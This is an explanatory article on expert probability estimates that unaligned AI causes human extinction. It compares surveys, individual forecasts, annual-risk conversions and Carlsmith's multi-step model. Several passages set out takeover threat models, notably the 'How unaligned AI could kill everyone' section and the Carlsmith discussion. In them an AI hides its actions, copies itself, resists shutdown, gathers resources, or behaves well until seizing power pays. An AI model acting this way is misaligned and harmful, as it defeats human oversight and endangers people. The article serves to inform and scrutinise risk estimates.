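# Expert estimates of the risk that unaligned AI causes human extinction, and how they compare with nuclear accidents and other familiar risks

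## What does an estimate of extinction risk from AI claim?

An estimate of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability someone assigns to AI killing every human being, usually before a given date. Many of these estimates concern unaligned (or misaligned) AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Researchers had shared such estimates with each other for years before September 2026, when a resignation at a leading AI company brought them to a mass audience.

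On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, in a series of posts, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train AI models. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

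Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the two posts side by side, so it is clear who wrote what. Some coverage still confused them. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits Hubinger in the body, but the headline combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline into a forecast neither had given.

Sceptics saw the warnings as advertising, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon denied this and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested (he still held equity in OpenAI). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but he also admitted in his post that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), which would be an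 odd thing to advertise.

### How unaligned AI could kill everyone

Most people who fear this outcome imagine an AI that causes harm by pursuing its goals, rather than one that hates people. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes a typical case, in which someone gives a very capable autonomous system a broad environmental goal without specifying everything else that humans value, and the system becomes extremely good at achieving the goal as stated. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, described the longer-run version to IT Brew for *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). In her account, AI agents with their own goals would gather resources to achieve them and would eventually replace humans. The argument hardly depends on what the goals are, because money, computers and energy help with nearly any goal. So does staying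 switched on, which puts the system in conflict with anyone who tries to correct it or shut it down.

Present systems could not win such a conflict, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, in a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can follow. Such a system might hide its actions, copy itself and resist shutdown. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. If that happens, "most people could die",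 he said in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger did not specify how an AI would kill people, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested some ways in an AFP report in Gulf News. An AI that judged humans to be in its way could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or could provoke a nuclear war by hacking early-warning systems. Russell added that the real method might be one nobody has thought of, just as chimpanzees could not list the ways in which humans might wipe them out. That explains why the accounts are vague, but it also means that outsiders can check little of what they claim.

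### Outcome, deadline, conditions and cause

A person's estimate is informally called P(doom), after the notation P(x) for the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about AI in public.

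"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. So two people can give the same P(doom) and believe quite different things. A clear estimate has to specify the outcome, the deadline, the conditions and the cause.

Christiano's answers from April 2023 show how much one person's estimate can vary when only the question changes. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the answers and the parts that make them up. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

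| Event | Christiano's probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

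A journalist could defensibly quote 46%, 22%, 20% or 11% as "Christiano's P(doom)". None is an estimate of extinction in the strict sense, the death of all humans, because by "most" Christiano meant more than half. Of the 22% probability of AI takeover, 11 points are for futures in which most people die within the ten years, and the rest is mainly for futures in which AI is in charge and most people are still alive. The 46% is close to an estimate of what philosophers call existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. Even that category is not sharply defined. A commenter on the same post pointed out that a dictatorship propped up by AI might last a thousand years and then end, which is neither a good future nor an irreversible one.

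Careful writers say at the start which outcome they are estimating. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does so in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he uses "x-risk", which elsewhere usually abbreviates "existential risk", to mean only extinction by AI. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and the words in brackets could add a lot to the claim or very little.

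An estimate's deadline matters as much as the outcome it describes. Hubinger's estimate runs to about September 2036 and Coxon's to the end of the decade. Christiano's 20% and 46% cover a period that starts only when someone builds powerful AI. Many quoted figures have no deadline. Such a figure can't be smaller than the same person's figure for the next ten years, because it covers those years and all the years after them.

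Conditions are harder to spot, because speakers often leave them unsaid. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if somebody builds superhuman AI. Then

P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(extinction, given superhuman AI).

To use hypothetical numbers, a person might think superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving this decade and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone within the decade. That person can honestly report the risk as 20%, assuming superhuman AI arrives, or 10%, including the chance that it doesn't. If two people with these same beliefs report different numbers, a listener will think they disagree.

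An estimate also depends on what people are expected to do about the danger. Christiano's 2023 answers allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked about a world without such efforts, Christiano raised the 15% for takeover by human-built systems to about 50%, and thought 80–90% plausible for eventual takeover if the neglect continued indefinitely. Christiano doubted, though, that "no effort" describes a fully coherent scenario. Coxon's claim is also conditional. In a BBC interview quoted in Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, Coxon saw a "strong chance" of everyone dying "if we don't slow down". Someone who agrees with that could still give a low overall estimate because they expect a slowdown.

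Some estimates of extinction risk from AI include causes other than unaligned AI. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die, and 9 of those 20 percentage points do not involve AI takeover. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* replies to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. It gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity, and maybe an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. The total is about four times the figure for misalignment alone. Russell thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

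Hubinger's statement does fairly well by these standards. It specifies an outcome, the death of all humans, and a deadline of a decade. It names no conditions, so it presumably already accounts for whatever precautions people will take and the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive within the decade. The cause has to be inferred. Hubinger wrote about superintelligence and the lack of a plan to align it, which suggests unaligned AI, but did not exclude misuse. The figure is a minimum, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Most of the press kept the "more than", but Chen's headline gave just 10%.

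### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. One standard way to interpret such a number is to compare it with a lottery. A person whose probability is 10% considers the event exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten at random. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, is a frequency, calculated by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. Nobody can calculate a frequency for human extinction by AI, because it has never happened and could happen only once.

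People who give these estimates often say they are rough. Christiano told readers to treat his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his day job. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is among the most quoted, told CNN that anybody who produces such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in the Gulf News report.

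Estimates of extinction risk convey what people believe, but Abbass is right that they aren't based on measurement, so they lack the authority of a count. Someone who says 10% rejects some other beliefs, such as that extinction by AI is a fantasy or that it is nearly certain, and a listener can ask for the reasons. Inside a lab, according to Axios, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas someone outside hears a failure rate.

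In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not think the experts' estimates are close to reality. They suggest reading them instead as a sign that experts across the field are reporting an emergency. This is a reasonable way to treat a warning, but if the estimates express only alarm, nobody can compare them with a reactor's accident rate to tell which is larger, let alone by how much.

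A group's estimates can be summarized by the median, which describes the typical respondent, or by the mean, which also reflects how high the highest answers are. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 23.6%, and about three quarters of it comes from the 90% answer. If that researcher had answered 10% instead, the mean would have dropped to 7.6% and the median would have stayed the same. Answers about AI risk follow a similar pattern, with many low values and a few very high ones, so a report of what "the average expert" believes can mislead unless it says which average it uses.

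### From a total to an annual risk

Engineers and regulators mostly state risk per year, while estimates of AI risk usually cover a decade or a century. To compare them, one has to convert. If the annual risk a is the same every year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − a)^n. This has to equal 1 − p, where p is the risk over the whole period, and so

a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1.05%, or 1 in 95, because the tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895. The same 10% over a century is 0.105% a year, or 1 in 950. A "10% risk" with no deadline could therefore mean either of two annual risks that differ tenfold. The headline that attached Hubinger's percentage to 2030 also changed the implied annual risk, though by less. A 10% risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than twice the annual risk when the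 10% covers a decade.

Dividing the total risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when the total is small (10% over ten years is about 1% a year), but a much too low one when the total is large. A 90% risk over ten years is 20.6% a year, while division gives 9%.

The formula spreads the risk evenly across the years, but hardly anyone in this debate believes it is even. Hubinger thinks present models pose little danger but fears systems that do not exist yet. If the first five years of the decade carried no risk, each of the remaining five would carry about 2.1%, or 1 in 48. The 1.05% is therefore an average over the decade, useful for comparison with other averages but not as a forecast for a particular year such as 2027. Christiano's 20% converts to 2.2% a year, but those years begin only once someone has built AI that makes human labour obsolete. Assigning that risk to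 particular calendar years would also require a forecast of when that will happen.

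## What probabilities do AI safety researchers and other experts give?

Experts' estimates of P(doom) range from less than 0.01% to 99.99%. The table lists estimates from named people, newest first. Most figures dated "by 2025" come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI that gives a percentage for each person but no date, outcome or deadline. Where a person's own words are available elsewhere, the table uses those instead.

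| Person | Figure | Date | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | autumn 2026 | human extinction | none reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | autumn 2026 | human extinction | none reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026 | human extinction | three years |
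| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% (elsewhere 99.99%) | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
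| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | more than 95% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | more than 80% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Holden Karnofsky, AI safety strategist | 50% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report | 20% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
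| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | 10–30% (elsewhere about 20%) | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | by 2025 | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, from AI or from people using it | none reported |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | less than 0.01% | by 2025 | "doom", undefined | none reported |
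| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, now on its board | 46% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI |

Lists of these estimates sometimes misstate what a number referred to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Amodei among people who have estimated the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But Amodei's 10–25% was the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It included failures of people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself, so it covers much more than extinction caused by unaligned AI.

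Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's 46% directly after a figure for extinction, although he gave only 11% to most people dying because of an AI takeover. He has not published an updated percentage, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

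Yudkowsky's figure has been quoted without its condition. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he refuses to give a softened percentage, and he and Soares claim in their book that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Hinton has two rows because he answered two different questions. Scribner reports that he told CNN 10–20% in August 2026 and called such numbers "gut feeling". In an earlier interview, which Fortune quotes, he gave the same range as the chance that AI systems take over. In September he told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as Hinton saying that there is a 10% chance. Taken literally, his two estimates imply that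 an AI takeover would have at least a 50% chance of killing everyone within that decade (10% out of at most 20%). He probably did not mean the numbers that exactly, since he calls them guesses.

Yampolskiy and LeCun are at the two extremes. Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while LeCun puts it below 0.01%. LeCun has also said that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison ranks the two risks, but readers can get a number from it only if they already have a probability for nuclear holocaust.

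The highest recent estimates come from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Williams's estimate of 70% within three years if the world does nothing to slow down. Spread evenly, that is a 33% chance each year, a much more alarming claim than Hubinger's. Irving and Nanda spoke in video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released after Coxon's resignation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving compared the odds to a coin toss, and that Nanda puts the risk at 10% or more and considers even 10% absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are unrepresentative, because it found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. The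 interviews show that some insiders hold such views, but not how common those views are.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In a survey, everyone answers the same question about the same outcome and deadline, but the result depends heavily on who responds. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The summit is a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk and AI safety, run by a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

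The question did not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end humanity's prospects. It also includes disempowerment, which respondents understood in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives now. Each respondent's answer is therefore an upper limit on their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI alone, and some of those estimates are probably much lower.

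When the organisers published the results, a critic called the process an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and then announced that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers conceded that the guest list leaned towards one school of thought, but replied that the memos' prominence had soon depended on attendees' votes, that many people had probably answered before reading them, and that the results showed a wide range of views.

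The argument about memos mostly concerned a different part of the survey, which asked which dangers deserve more money and staff. Who was invited matters more for the 25% median. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AI poses little danger seldom become leaders in AI safety, so a group of those leaders was likely to give a high median.

A survey of an audience at Harvard shows how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event about existential risk from AI, attendees gave a mean probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% to nearly the same question in 2023. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the Harvard question described AI development as "unimpeded", and part from the two years of AI progress in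 between. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their mean was higher even than that of the safety leaders, who presumably knew far more about it.

### From a takeover estimate to an extinction estimate

Many safety researchers estimate the chance that AI takes over, and a listener who wants the chance of extinction has to do one more step. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, supplied both parts in a discussion of the summit survey. He put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. For what would follow, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

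0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%, roughly a quarter of the number that Shlegeris would give if someone asked about takeover.

Greenblatt also expects an AI takeover to kill about half of the people alive, averaged over all the ways it could go. If a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, the other three quarters must kill about a third of humanity on average. On these numbers, the chance that a randomly chosen person dies because of a takeover that happens in the next ten years is 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%, nearly twice the 9% chance of extinction. Someone worried about their own family would care more about the 17.5%, while a philosopher who thinks mainly about future generations would care more about the chance of extinction, or perhaps the 35% chance of takeover.

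The 9% also combines two time limits. The takeover has to occur within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any human extinction it causes in the 300 years after that, except where people make an informed choice to die out. These beliefs therefore imply at most a 9% chance of extinction by takeover within the decade. That is still close to the figures from Hubinger and Hinton, although Shlegeris's "35%" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" seem far apart when heard on their own.

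### What AI researchers in general answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers, most of whom don't work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The team wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied.

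Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, at random. The first asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first but covered only the next 100 years. The median was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. The mean was 16.2% for the first and 14.4% for the third.

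Taken together, these medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from all of them combined, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But mentioning a specific cause appears to have made extinction seem more likely, and an effect that can double the median is large relative to a median of 5%.

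Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made the main complaint, and other critics objected to the response rate, the funding and asking the question at all. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers each criticism in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) and explains that some were mistakes. For instance, about 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, but only a quarter saw the 100-year version, which can make it look as if only a quarter answered at all. Few people dropped out midway, and the median would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least worried. Most of the funding went on paying respondents about $50 each, to raise the response rate and so reduce bias.

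The response rate is a better objection, since only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its size. Based on an analysis of 199 surveys, Grace would expect a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are contacted, and a comparable 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. If half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, the survey directly shows that only about 7% of the researchers contacted hold that opinion. Whether the result extends to the rest depends on why they did not reply.

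Grace has some good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not create the 5% median, even if they replied more often than others. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so worried people had little reason to be especially keen to reply. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about that impact only "a little" or "very little", the median was also 5%. Differences in who replied could still have biased the results somewhat. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied somewhat less often than average and saw more risk.

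If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same median as everyone else, then 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace considered a similar worry, that respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues had found that people's extinction probabilities fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that somebody who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that the many answers of 10% or 50% are unlikely to all stand for tiny probabilities. She adds that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher answers. These points make it unlikely that respondents simply wrote the wrong number, but they don't show that respondents held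 a stable belief before someone asked them for one. Grace herself says that the numbers are rough estimates and that nobody should rely on the exact values.

Grace also admits that nobody knows how much of the survey's 5% is for extinction and how much is for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. The data therefore don't support the newspapers' reading of the 5% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

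### The round published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), and that 1,580 respondents remained after they removed people invited by mistake. On the basic version of the question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

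Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the new round the share was 51% across the three versions, just enough to put the median at 10%. The mean, which is less sensitive to this rounding, rose by about two points.

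The new round is also old by the standards of AI, since respondents answered 21 months before publication. It probably under-represents people at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents. They include many of the people who know most about the newest systems and whose careers and shares are tied to those systems.

A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing human extinction and still worry more about the problems it is already causing. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had more than 4,000 respondents, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

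### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, about AI. Its questions about risk refer to deaths rather than "disempowerment". The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which today would be more than 800 million people. The forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe directly under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

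| AI-caused global catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for the two later dates and by about twelve for 2030. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Those who gave lower estimates often expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

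The overall probability also depends on how likely each scenario is. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier wave gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines answers from different waves, and one reader has argued that the summary misreports what respondents said about the scenarios. For anyone who now expects rapid progress, the 10% estimate is the relevant one.

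The same experts think smaller disasters are much more likely. They gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts' estimates for a global catastrophe are low because they doubt that AI will do harm on that scale, rather than because they expect it to be safe in general.

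### What 272 experts counted as catastrophic

A study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland produced percentages that look much higher, and newspapers have quoted them beside estimates of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers, a procedure called the Delphi method. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years.

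The top level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments carry on as they are, the highest figure for any of the 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. With practical safety measures in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

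Meeting any one of the three thresholds was enough, and the financial one is by far the easiest to reach. A bad cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to picture. They also warn that the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so nobody can add up the 24 figures to get a total. "Dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from malicious people and ordinary malfunctions as well as unaligned AI.

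NDTV cited a 10% estimate from this study directly after Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans, as an example of a less alarming estimate. It is much less alarming than the matching percentages suggest, because the study's figure is for a million deaths, about one eight-thousandth of the world's population.

The LEAP experts' smaller "harm event" has the same financial threshold, and they gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. If that answer assumed, like their previous one, that the event happens at some point, the overall chance is nearer 16%. Either figure is close to the other panel's 21.5% for a disaster of roughly the same size. The LEAP experts gave at most a 1% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

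### The spread for matching outcomes and deadlines

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version with figures from March 2026, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave AI roughly 3%. The table groups the estimates that have both a clear outcome and a deadline.

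| Outcome | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least $100 billion of damage, or passes another threshold for serious harm | 2030 or 2031 | LEAP experts 16–25%; MIT–Queensland panel 21.5% for the largest single risk |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | LEAP experts 1% (slow progress) to 5% (rapid) |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | LEAP experts 2% (slow) to 10% (rapid) |
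| AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | Metaculus users and tournament forecasters about 3% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100, or within 100 years | AI researchers in 2023, median 5% (from AI); safety leaders in 2026, median 25% (any cause) |
| AI kills all humans | about 2036 | Hubinger more than 10%; Hinton 10% "not unreasonable"; Shlegeris at most about 9% from takeover |

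Typical estimates for this century are much closer together than the individual figures at the start. Forecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at about 3%. AI researchers and safety leaders answered a broader question, with medians of 5% and 25%. Applying Greenblatt's ratio of one extinction for every four takeovers to the safety leaders' 25% would give about 6% for extinction alone. This is only a rough indication, because the 25% includes causes other than AI and Greenblatt allows three centuries for extinction to happen. Still, it shows how much of the gap between 3% and 25% could come from differences in what people count as doom.

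The estimates for the next ten years are harder to reconcile. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that every human will be dead by 2036. The median LEAP expert gives a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050, assuming rapid progress. That 5% includes extinction, so the expert's probability for extinction alone is presumably a good deal lower. Hubinger therefore gives at least twice the probability to a far worse event in less than half the time. The safety leaders' 25% can't be converted to a ten-year figure by spreading it evenly over the century, which would give about 4% per decade. Most of them probably expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all jobs, and their median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2033.

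Individual experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question about the same period. The 59 safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Among the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, the most worried quarter gave probabilities at least 25 times as high as those of the least worried quarter.

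## How does a researcher arrive at such a number?

Most of the estimates quoted so far came without a calculation. The best-known exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith split the path to disaster into six steps, gave each step a probability assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six together. All six numbers are judgements. Nuclear engineers also multiply probabilities, in what they call probabilistic risk assessment, but they can take many of theirs from the failure records of pumps and valves.

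### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

The steps are about AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would let them do.

| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
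| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Permanent human disempowerment also counts as an existential catastrophe, so this is not an estimate of extinction. Carlsmith also left out other dangers from AI.

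Splitting the question lets people look for evidence about one step at a time, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does for misalignment and power-seeking. But evidence about a step rarely settles its probability, and the 40% for disempowerment is an example. An AI that seeks power still has to get it, perhaps while companies, banks and governments are watching for such attempts. Like the less worried LEAP forecasters, Carlsmith thinks that smaller failures, such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, may come first and prompt recalls, laws and treaties. On the other hand, AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, careful developers might lose out to careless ones, and a system with long-term goals might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk. These considerations are sensible, but they don't show that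 the probability is 40% rather than 20% or 60%. Using 20% would change the final answer to 2.6%, and using 60% would change it to 7.7%.

In an internet forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith quotes his own footnote, in which he reports that low and high values for the steps gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Moderate differences at each step can produce this 400-fold range. If all six steps had the same probability, 32% each would give 0.1%, and 86% each would give 40%.

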